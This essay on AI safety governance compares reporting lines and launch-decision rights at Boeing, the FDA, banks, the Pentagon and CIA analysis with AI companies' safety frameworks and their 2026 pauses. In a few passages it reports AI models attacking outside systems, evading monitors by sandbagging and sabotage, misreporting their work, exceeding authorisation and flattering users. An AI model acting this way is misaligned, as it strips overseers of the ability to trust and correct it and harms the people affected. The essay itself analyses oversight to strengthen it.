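Boeing changed its reporting lines after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Until then, engineers working on an airliner reported mainly to that airliner's business managers, who had cost and delivery targets, and only secondarily to the company's chief engineer. In September 2019 Boeing announced that its engineers would report to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. It also set up a central safety organisation with a reporting line to a committee of the board.

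Some Boeing employees check designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. In February 2024, the FAA published a report by an expert panel that Congress had ordered. It found that Boeing's restructuring had left managers fewer opportunities to interfere with these employees or retaliate against them. But some opportunities remained, particularly through salaries and the rankings Boeing uses to help decide whom to furlough.

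A company can change who receives a finding without fully changing who can punish the person who made it. An AI company that moves its testers under a new executive should also check who writes their performance reviews. If product managers still supply most of the comments, the testers still partly answer to them.

Some risks do not depend on the reporting line. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not put back four bolts, and who the design engineers reported to probably had little to do with it.

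### The drug safety office

At the FDA, the US drug regulator, the office that approved new drugs and the office that looked for harm from drugs on the market already had separate budgets and sat in parallel branches of the same centre. Even so, *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a safety office that often had trouble getting a response to its findings.

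| In fiscal year 2005 | Approval office | Safety office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 715 | 106 |
| Spending | $110.6 million | $26.9 million |
| Role once a drug is on sale | Decides what to do | Advises the approval office |

The approval office also set most of the safety office's tasks. The division that watched for harmful side effects completed about 600 safety reviews in fiscal year 2004. The approval office had requested 71 percent of them, and the division had initiated only 7 percent itself, a share that had been falling. The division sent its finished reviews to the approval office, which might then have to conclude that a drug it had approved was too dangerous to sell.

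The approval office also largely controlled whether the FDA's outside advisers heard safety findings, because it set the agenda for most of their meetings. In February 2004 it kept a safety analyst from presenting his finding that antidepressants were linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. The office considered the analysis too preliminary because drug companies might have classified the cases inconsistently, and it asked outside experts to review the cases again. The analyst thought the data were good enough to discourage most antidepressant prescriptions for children during that review. The heads of the approval office and the drug centre later told GAO that keeping him from presenting had been a mistake. In October 2004, the FDA ordered a prominent warning about the risk.

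It is less clear who was right about Arava, an arthritis drug. Safety staff recommended in 2002 that the FDA withdraw it because of liver damage, and the approval office kept their analysis out of an advisory meeting the next year. The office argued that some of the cases didn't meet the definition of acute liver failure and that the drug had not caused some of the others. Arava stayed on sale, and the FDA strengthened its liver warning in 2010. The approval office's doctors had to consider what patients would take instead, while the safety staff concentrated on harm, so a disagreement between them didn't prove that either side was hiding something.

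Staff in both offices said they usually agreed with each other. But some safety staff said their reports could fall into a "black hole", and the approval office's director conceded that his staff probably did not explain why they rejected recommendations. The safety office kept no record of the actions it recommended, so it couldn't give GAO a summary for 2004, and nobody could calculate how often the approval office ignored its recommendations. The FDA had formal procedures for settling disputes over drug safety, but no one had used them, and GAO thought staff might not regard them as independent enough.

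The safety office and its predecessors also had eight directors in ten years, four of them temporary. Drug safety disputes can last for years, so a new director would often have to learn the history of an argument before joining it. This problem has little to do with the reporting line, and a company could cause it by reorganising its safety team every year.

In 2005, the FDA appointed a permanent safety director and created a Drug Safety Oversight Board, on which the two offices had equal numbers of votes and nobody could vote on a drug whose approval or safety review they had worked on. GAO still called for further action in testimony to Congress in 2007. Congress then gave the FDA power to require safety studies and label changes after approval, which strengthened the agency against drug companies but did not settle how much weight the safety office should have inside the agency.

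### Organisations that had no accident

These official inquiries began because something had gone wrong, so their evidence is hard to interpret. Suppose that 80 out of 100 organisations pay their safety staff from the budgets of the projects they check, and that this has no effect on accidents. If five organisations have accidents, about four of them will have this arrangement, and the inquiries into those four may well blame it.

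The Columbia Board partly avoided this problem by also studying three programmes with good records. Naval Reactors, which oversees the nuclear propulsion of American warships, had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The other two were the Navy's programme to prevent flooding in submarines and the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. In all three, the people who judged technical safety did not answer to managers with a budget and schedule to meet.

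The Board reported that 2.9 percent of the launches the Aerospace Corporation checked had failed, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. Some of the difference may be because the Air Force used more proven rockets or paid for more testing. The Board also chose these programmes because they had done well, and did not look for organisations with the same separation and a poor record, so the comparison can't show how often separation works.

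The shuttle's later record doesn't settle the question either. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the last 22. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68 percent.

### Risk officers at banks

Banks provide a better comparison, because hundreds of them went through the same financial crisis. Many had a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees all the risks a bank takes. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared how American banks had organised risk oversight in 2006 with how their shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008. It covered 372 banks but had data on reporting lines for only 85, most of them large.

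The table gives each estimated difference in percentage points, adjusted for size, capital, earlier returns and other features. The ranges are 95 percent intervals calculated from the published results.

| Risk officer's position in 2006 | Banks | Difference in share return | Range | Difference in return on equity, 2007–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the board | 7 | +24 | +7 to +41 | +9.5 |
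| Reports to the chief executive | 6 | −28 | −55 to 0 | −16.6 |
| Sits on the executive board | 31 | −4 | −17 to +9 | +0.4 |

These effects are very large, given that the average bank in this group lost 26 percent of its share value. But they are estimated from 13 banks, so one or two unusual banks could change the result a lot. A seat among the top executives made no clear difference.

The second row is also hard to explain by the reporting line alone. It compares six banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive mainly with banks whose risk officer reported to someone else or that had no such officer. Aebi and colleagues note that before the crisis most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief and had no influence on strategy. If access to the top helps, the six banks should have done better than the others. Aebi and colleagues suggest that the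 chief executive wanted growth and neglected the risk officer's concerns, but a finance chief normally works for the same chief executive, so the same could have happened at the other banks. Something else about the six banks may have hurt them.

The results for risk committees suggest that how a bank uses its structure matters. Banks with a separate risk committee did worse than those without one unless the committee met often. The estimates imply that a committee had to meet about six or seven times a year for its bank to do as well as one without a committee, but committees met about four times a year on average.

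*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) measured the strength of banks' risk management more broadly, by combining several features, such as the risk officer's rank, into an index. During the financial crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, less risk of extreme losses and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score also preceded a lower risk of extreme losses and higher profits relative to assets. Because the index combines several features, it can't show how much any one of them contributed.

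Careful banks may be the ones that appoint strong risk officers, which would make the officer a sign of caution rather than its cause. A reckless bank that copied the arrangement would then gain little. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no statistical method to rule this out, but they did check whether the banks' losses in an earlier crisis, in 1998, could account for their result. In the larger sample, banks that had done badly in 1998 tended to do badly again, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk can last for a decade. The reporting-line results still held after this check, but it covered only 75 banks, and 1998 losses predicted little within that group.

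In an earlier version of their study, Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself between 2000 and 2008. This removes the effect of any permanent difference between careful and careless banks, but it can't fully remove the effect of changes in a bank's attitude to risk. For example, a new chief executive who dislikes risk might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest investments in the same year, which would make the promotion look more effective than it was.

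### When the law requires a risk officer

A legal requirement helps with the selection problem because it applies to careless banks too. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* compared banks that the law forced to change with those that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with those just below. Neither requirement had a detectable effect on risk.

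This study is the best evidence here that creating a formal post may change little. It is weaker evidence about reporting lines, because it tested whether banks had a risk officer and a committee, not whom the officer reported to. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it may also give that officer little influence, but a company that creates a safety post to satisfy a regulator or the press could easily do the same.

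Appointing a risk officer might even make things worse. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied the years around the turn of the century, when many banks appointed chief risk officers in response to new regulatory policies. The banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives then soared. One explanation is that the risk officers wanted to use derivatives to show they could raise profits for a given level of risk. The other, which Pernell suggests in an article from the University of Toronto, is that other managers became less careful because they believed someone else was handling the problem and so had less reason to police themselves.

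The first explanation applies to an AI safety team that has to justify its budget by helping products launch. Such a team may come to prefer problems it can solve with a filter over those that require delaying the launch. The second applies to engineers who assume that a separate team will catch whatever they miss. Naval Reactors avoids some of these problems by making safety the job of the engineers who own the technical requirements, not of a separate office that watches them.

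An AI company can check whether its arrangement works before an accident happens. It could record every serious finding in the safety team's words, what the launch committee read about it, who replied and what changed. A few months of these records would show whether findings get weaker before they reach the committee. The FDA's safety office could not find this out for 2004. The records would miss anything staff were afraid to write down, so someone outside the reporting line would also have to ask the testers privately what they had left out.

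## Who can delay a launch

Even a finding that reaches the launch committee in the tester's own words may change nothing if nobody there has to act on it. Whether it delays the launch depends on what the safety team has the authority to decide and what the company does by default when the evidence is unclear.

### Four kinds of decision right

A safety team has the least power over a launch when it can only advise, because an executive hears its advice and then decides. A veto that leaders can override is stronger, because the launch stops when the team objects and somebody senior has to restart it. If the company requires a sign-off, the launch waits until a named person approves it. The company can also write a rule that stops work until the model passes a test, whatever anyone thinks of the model by then.

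| Decision right | What happens if nobody acts | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The launch goes ahead | The safety team has to convince an executive that the model is too dangerous |
| Veto that leaders can override | The launch goes ahead | The safety team needs grounds to object, and leaders then have to justify overruling it |
| Required sign-off | The launch waits | The product group has to convince the signer that the model is safe enough |
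| Rule that stops work until a test is passed | The launch waits | The product group has to produce the test result |

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. After its repair, the invented coding assistant switched off its log in 1 of 40 sessions. Suppose the company tolerates at most 1 failure in 100. One failure in 40 sessions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 800 to about 1 in 9, so the safety team can't show that the assistant is over the limit and the product group can't show that it is under. If the safety team can only advise, the assistant will probably launch. If the team has to sign off, the launch waits for another retest, which would need about 300 sessions without a failure.

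When an executive overrides a safety team's veto, it is clear who made the decision. When NASA's chief engineer and head of safety opposed a shuttle launch in 2006, it was widely known that the administrator had overruled them. An executive who doesn't follow a safety team's memo can later say that the memo was unclear. But a safety team may use its veto sparingly, since doing so annoys people it has to keep working with.

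If a launch requires someone's sign-off, and that person is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful products, they have a reason to delay launches that are safe enough. A test fixed in advance avoids some of this problem because people argue about the standard when they write the test, months before the launch date. But the test can only cover dangers that somebody foresaw, and anyone with the authority to rewrite it can end a delay by changing the standard.

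### OpenAI's advisers, executives and directors

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards before any launch that the company's Preparedness Framework covers. It can recommend the launch, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, the same leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can also decide without the group, which can advise them but has no power to "filibuster".

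OpenAI's board of directors has more power. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from the company's leaders, and the board can reverse a decision. When OpenAI made the committee independent in September 2024, it gave the committee authority to delay launches over safety concerns (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*). Zico Kolter chairs the committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit whose board it belongs to, the committee governs safety practices across all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company.

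However, the framework does not require every launch to wait for the committee. The directors can veto a release only if they learn of a doubtful decision in time and choose to intervene, possibly days before the launch. The framework also lets any employee ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive material, so unfavorable results can become known that way too.

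The burden of proof at OpenAI shifts to the company as a model becomes more dangerous. Automated tests first give a rough indication of whether the model has reached a threshold. If the scores stay below a preset level, the advisory group may recommend no further action, so anyone who still suspects a danger has to make the case. From the High threshold up, the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough. At the Critical threshold, under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

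OpenAI also shifted the burden of proof at the earlier step. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators, says OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. A tester then only has to show that the model could be over the threshold. This became important in August 2026.

One clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce it. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. Even so, a competitor's launch could weaken the case for holding back a model at OpenAI.

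### What remains of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outran its safety procedures. The chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether the company had met its requirements, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust oversaw them. The Trust, which chooses directors, is a body of outsiders created to have no financial stake in Anthropic.

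Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the promise, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company now publishes a roadmap of planned safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models instead.

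Some required approvals remain. A company can justify a release by arguing that its model adds little to the danger other companies' models already create. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must approve if Anthropic relies partly on this argument. The requirement is sensible because companies in a race can always make the argument, and staff who want to launch have an incentive to believe it.

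In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi counts such approvals by senior executives, the board and the Trust among the few parts of the new policy that matter. He doesn't regard the rest as binding, since Anthropic can change the text whenever it likes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. A promise that the company can edit five months later still has some value, because people notice the edit, but it can't hold the company to a delay its leaders no longer want.

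The Responsible Scaling Officer is also in an awkward position. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. He understands the models far better than an outside compliance officer would. But he also helps lead the research that a pause would interrupt, and he publicly defended dropping the promise on the grounds that rivals were "blazing ahead".

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

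Under the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind would not make a model with a dangerous level of ability generally available until a corporate governance body had judged the written safety case adequate. The framework gave three internal councils as examples of such a body but did not specify which would decide.

Under Microsoft's framework of the same month, the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, would make the decision. Microsoft also promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce. Under Meta's framework, the company would not release a high-risk model and would stop developing a critical-risk one, but a group of its own leaders would decide which category applied.

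All three companies thus had a strict rule but relied on someone's judgement to decide when it applied. OpenAI's framework does the same. This judgement is hard to avoid because no automatic test can determine whether a model would help someone build a weapon. As a result, the person who classifies the model often has more influence over the launch than the person who formally approves it.

### How the EU code assigns responsibility

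The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is more specific about who should do what. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though Meta declined to sign that summer. The chapter on safety and security divides responsibility for the most serious risks into four parts:

- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
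- Ownership of the risks belongs to the executives who run the business and to the managers below them.
- Support and monitoring belongs to at least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer.
- Assurance, the checking of whether the whole arrangement works, belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit.

Under the code, the executive for support and monitoring must not also be responsible for activities that create the risk, such as research and product development. By that standard, neither Kaplan nor OpenAI's joint head of research and safety could fill the role, though either company could comply by giving it to somebody else. The code also expects signatories to provide people, money, information and computing power for these duties, which addresses the budget problem that NASA left unsolved.

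OpenAI's regulatory framework names the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited as the body that oversees these risks for EU purposes. For details of who decides on a release, it refers back to the arrangement in which the chief executive makes the final decision. The subsidiary's board could presumably keep a model off the European market, but it is harder to see how the board would stop a training run in the United States.

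This division of duties does not require that the monitoring executive be able to stop a launch, so a fully independent executive might still only be able to give advice.

### Scores for twelve published policies

Stelling and colleagues' study of twelve companies' safety policies shows that such documents are usually vague about authority. The researchers turned established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria and scored each policy on all of them. They recorded the supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores so that readers could check them.

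Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The median was 20 percent for governance and zero for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75 percent on that last criterion, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each got 25 percent for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Companies did better on describing the steps that lead to a launch decision, but Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

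Low governance scores are more revealing than low scores for measuring risk. Nobody yet knows how to calculate the chance that a new model will help cause a catastrophe, but a company needs no new science to name a person who must approve a launch. A company that combined the best governance practices already used by the twelve companies would have scored 75 percent.

Legal caution may explain some of the vagueness. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, and that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A lawyer who reads a draft promise to stop training will probably suggest "may consider" instead. The fine is trivial for a company like OpenAI, but a public finding that it violated its own framework could hurt it more.

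These scores describe the 2025 versions of the documents. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and OpenAI has added the framework for regulators and its three-stage reviews. The study also measured only whether a commitment was present, so the scores don't show whether the company kept it. The events of 2026 give some evidence about how the companies acted.

### The Pentagon's testing office

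Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 with an unusual mix of powers. Its director approves the plans for testing major weapons under realistic conditions. A weapon may not go into full production until those tests are complete and the director has reported to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon works. But the director has no vote on production, so officials can still buy a weapon after a damning report.

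The office therefore only advises, but by law, everyone must wait for its advice and people outside the department must receive it. This protects findings from being softened as they pass up the hierarchy. An AI company could copy this by requiring its head of safety to report to a board committee before each major launch, even if the chief executive disagrees with the report.

The F-35 fighter shows how people can work around such a rule. The Pentagon had planned to decide on full production in 2019, but the final tests ran years late and it didn't decide until March 2024. By then the manufacturer had delivered more than 900 aircraft, several hundred of them after 2019, under what the law calls low-rate production. The rule delayed the formal decision, but most of the effects of full production happened anyway. An AI company that needs approval for "general availability" could similarly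 give a model to its own staff and many early customers before getting that approval.

The law still required programmes to wait for the director's verdict after Hegseth's 2025 staff cuts, but the cuts halved the number of people who could check the testing behind it.

### The pauses of August 2026

OpenAI stopped work twice in the summer of 2026 for overlapping reasons. After its models attacked Hugging Face, it suspended research-cluster runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how engineers reviewed the suspended work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. Safety and alignment work moved to new, more secure systems first.

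The other stop concerned Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its tests and from expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced a pause in all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Nobody had shown that the model was over the threshold, but OpenAI treated doubt as enough reason to pause, as the framework for regulators had suggested.

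The pause was narrower than the older framework seemed to require. That document called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, but some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, or that the new controls were the safeguards in question. Both answers are reasonable, and they show how much discretion the company had, because it was writing the standard in the same weeks that the standard was delaying its work. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model came near this level, but it had not done so by 18 August.

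OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. By then, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run (on 28 August) and had strengthened its protections enough, in its own judgement, to release the model. OpenAI made the model generally available as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It is unknown how long the launch was delayed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the intended date had been unclear.

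The evidence for release was substantial. One test was built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

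A rule that no model may be harder to monitor than its predecessor would have stopped this launch. OpenAI had no such rule, so someone had to decide whether the model's better behaviour justified releasing a model that was harder to monitor. People can reasonably disagree about that decision, and an approver with no responsibility for research or revenue might have asked for more time.

None of these announcements identifies who ordered or ended the pauses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, explained the pauses to the press. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Glaese as saying that staff could not continue their work until the requirements were met. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to Sam Altman or someone he had chosen. The government did not order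 the delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

Pressure from staff may have contributed to the pause. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. If he is right, the researchers had some influence over the schedule, though no framework mentions this influence and it lasts only while the company fears losing them.

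### Who may stop a run at night

After the attack, OpenAI also gave people well below the chief executive a small part of its power to stop work. If a monitor detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

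This change reverses the burden of proof more clearly than any other at these companies. Work now continues only if somebody is confident that there is no problem, whereas previously somebody had to be confident enough of a problem to interrupt their colleagues. The change is particularly useful on a weekend, when the people on call are likely to be junior and to have incomplete information.

The rule gives the duty to three teams jointly, including the research team whose run would stop. If safety staff think an alarm is real and researchers think it is obviously false, the published description includes no way to decide between them. A company could fix this by adding one sentence that lets any of the three teams pause the run and requires all three to agree before it restarts.

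OpenAI later made it quicker to stop a run. Its "Control Room" can cut off further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an instruction, IT之家 reports. The control is part of the shared system that runs the models, so someone with the right to stop a run can do so without the cooperation of whoever set up the experiment.

### One release cancelled and one that went ahead

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went beyond what they had authorised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it fell short of the company's standard for safety and alignment, according to the Greek outlet Reporter.gr, which relayed an interview in The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI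 announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference.

In an earlier case, OpenAI launched an update despite concerns from some expert testers. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users found that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. That May, it disclosed that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The automated test results were good, a trial group of users liked the update, and no test in the launch review measured flattery. OpenAI decided to launch, and later said this was the wrong decision.

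In 2025 the testers had only an impression that something was wrong, while the evidence for launching was numerical. They could only advise, so they would have had to prove there was a problem, and no test existed that could do that. After that episode, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch. By September 2026 it was also measuring dishonesty and overstepping directly, so the people with doubts about GPT-6.1 had numbers to cite too.

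Better tests are probably only part of the explanation. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and Altman had just endorsed a call to slow development. Holding the model back was also less of a setback than it looked. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that the company had released two other GPT-6 models the week before and had more on the way. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI planned to train the same underlying model further for later versions. An agent that misreports its own work is both a safety problem and a bad product, so product managers may have wanted to hold the model back as much as safety staff did.

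According to the reports, the company made the decision. Jain explained it, but nobody has said publicly whether her team held a veto, whether the advisory group recommended against release or whether Altman needed persuading. So outsiders can't tell whether the same people could have stopped a model customers would have loved.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company must wait 14 days before using newly trained models in research on their successors. The training run could start later than January if the safeguards aren't ready,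 according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026).

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security work. Six weeks is a substantial delay when, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are often a few months apart. The delay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading.

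The delay is evidence that a company may pause even when no written rule forces it to. It also makes the Stelling scores look less useful for predicting what a company will do, since Anthropic had just dropped the commitment that would have given reason to expect a delay. But a voluntary pause lasts only as long as the leaders who chose it still want it. The old rule was meant for cases where they would rather continue, and nobody has tested what Anthropic would do then.

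Amodei has called for a law that would let regulators block a model's release, and also its internal use or training, if they judged the risk unacceptable. No US federal regulator had that power over AI models when he wrote. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already asked a court for an injunction to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Such an injunction would put the burden of proof on OpenAI for every launch, including those its own safety staff supported.

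## What closeness to product teams gives and what it costs

Safety staff who spend months working beside a product team learn where the product is likely to fail. But when they support a launch, it may be because the model is safe or because they have grown close to colleagues who want to release it. Outsiders can rarely tell which, and the staff may not be sure themselves. American intelligence officers have argued about this trade-off since 1949, when two Yale professors who had worked in government intelligence disagreed about how close analysts should be to the officials they serve.

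### Kent's compromise and Kendall's objections

Sherman Kent had supervised the wartime studies of North African ports and railways at the Office of Strategic Services. In 1945 the government moved his research branch of 1,500 people to the State Department, which soon scattered the researchers among its regional offices, under the officials who made policy. Kent could not accept this and resigned. According to Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent then wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, partly to answer people in Washington who saw little need for an independent intelligence unit.

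Kent wanted analysts to have their own organisation and to keep asking policymakers what they needed to know. Analysts would "stand behind them with the book open at the right page", and compare possible courses of action on request without recommending one. If analysts worked directly for policymakers, he expected their bosses to use them as spare operational staff, fill their days with trivial questions and let research standards slip. Good administration could fix some of these problems, but Kent saw no remedy for analysts who slanted their findings to suit the boss's hopes or fears.

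Willmoore Kendall had run Latin American research at the State Department and then at the CIA's predecessor. In *The Function of Intelligence*, he reviewed Kent's book and agreed that analysts needed guidance, but disagreed with most of the rest. He complained that Kent's analysts were preoccupied with predicting events, when they should work out which parts of a situation American action could change. For example, he argued that an analyst should identify the factors that would decide whether Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France, and how outsiders could influence them, rather than try to predict the date.

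Kendall also disliked the rule that kept analysts out of domestic politics, because it stopped them from considering any policy except the current one. He wanted them to write for elected leaders instead of planners in the middle of the bureaucracy.

Kent had in mind an official who distrusts analysts and has strong preferences that anyone on his staff will pick up. Kendall was thinking of a leader who answers to voters, so the leader's goals are legitimate and the analyst's job is to help achieve them.

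The head of an AI product group is like Kendall's leader in that she can do more with a list of changes that would lower a failure rate than with a forecast that the model will fail. But nobody elected her, and most of the people a dangerous model might harm are not her customers, so helping her reach her goals may do nothing for those people. Kendall's argument seems stronger, then, as advice on how safety staff should present their findings than as a reason to put those staff under a product manager.

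This exchange was hardly a debate. Davis found no sign that Kent thought Kendall's review worth answering, and he judges that few people in 1949 shared Kendall's views. But those views have lasted, and Brown (2020) reopened the argument seventy years later in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong*.

### Which danger Kent thought was greater

In his 1949 book, Kent compares being too far from the users with being too close and concludes that "the greater danger is the one of being too far" (p. 195, quoted in Rovner's 2008 *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*). This matches Davis's account, in which Kent considered isolation from policymakers a greater danger than contamination by them. Heidenrich reports the opposite.

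Heidenrich's misreading is understandable, because Kent still recommended separation. He warned that letting policymakers absorb the analysts might be "too heroic a cure for both disease and patient". He seems to have thought that isolation was more dangerous than bias, but that bias was harder to correct.

Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, also came to talk much more about independence than about guidance in his later years there. Ford (1980), a veteran of that office, recalls in a tribute that Kent was certain analysts who went downtown to work with policymakers would end up serving power instead of truth. Ford wasn't convinced, because in some years the agency had kept close ties without corrupting its judgements. In the 1980s, CIA analysts cited Kent when they resisted Robert Gates, a senior manager who wanted them closer to policymakers, although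 much of what Gates asked for was in Kent's 1949 book.

Kent's lecture notes from the early 1970s are more useful here than his general rule, because he sorted the problem by task. *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003) reproduces long passages from them. Kent thought warnings failed because analysts and officials were too far apart. A warning is complete only when the official has heard it, believed it and acted on it. Officials know that analysts warn too often, for fear of a disaster that nobody predicted. Responding to even a minor crisis might also occupy 100 officers. Kent mainly suggested that the two sides talk more.

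He thought judgements about an adversary's intentions failed for the opposite reason. Analysts and officials came to share a belief, and then neither group noticed evidence against it. In September 1962 Kent's office estimated that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. After the missiles were found, Kent asked the government's four leading experts on the Soviet Union what they had thought at the time, and all four said they had believed the estimate.

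Kent's office was separate from the policymakers in 1962, but it still made the same mistake they did. AI companies face the same difficulty because safety testers and the researchers who train a model often have similar educations and read the same papers. If both groups assume that a model can't do something, the company may not test for it, whoever the testers report to.

### How findings change without an order

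Rovner defines politicisation as the manipulation of intelligence to reflect what policymakers want. He calls it direct when leaders intervene to change a particular conclusion, rewarding analysts who comply and threatening those who don't. Indirect politicisation works through hints about the desired answer, and is harder to investigate because there may be no order to find.

Choosing the questions is one way to influence findings. Rovner cites the memoirs of George Allen, an intelligence official during the Vietnam War, who wrote that military analysts had to produce "Headway Reports" covering only signs of progress. Every report could be accurate and the series could still mislead its readers. A safety team's reports could mislead in the same way if its manager only asked whether this month's safeguards were better than last month's.

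People can also change a finding by shortening it as they pass it on. A tester's "no failures in 300 sessions" may become "no failures found" on a slide, and then a claim that the model does not fail.

Staff may also stop reporting unwelcome findings, either out of fear or because they see no point. Kent wrote that when analysts realise there is no point in sending an official anything that contradicts his preconceptions, "intelligence is through". A tester whose warnings have gone unanswered might likewise stop writing them, even if nobody would punish her for it.

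The fourth way is to review only the unwelcome results. Checking a surprising result is good practice, so a manager who asks for another look can be sincere. The problem is that nobody may check the reassuring results as carefully. Suppose a test gives the wrong answer one time in five, whether a model is too dangerous to release or safe enough. The table compares three ways of using this test, assuming that each repetition is independent.

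| Rule | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a safe model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Test once and accept the result | 20% | 20% |
| Repeat only failed tests, up to three in all, and accept the first pass | 49% | 1% |
| Always test three times and go with the majority | 10% | 10% |

Repeating only the failed tests nearly eliminates false alarms, the effect the product group will notice. It also more than doubles the chance of releasing a dangerous model. Testing every model three times takes more work but reduces both errors.

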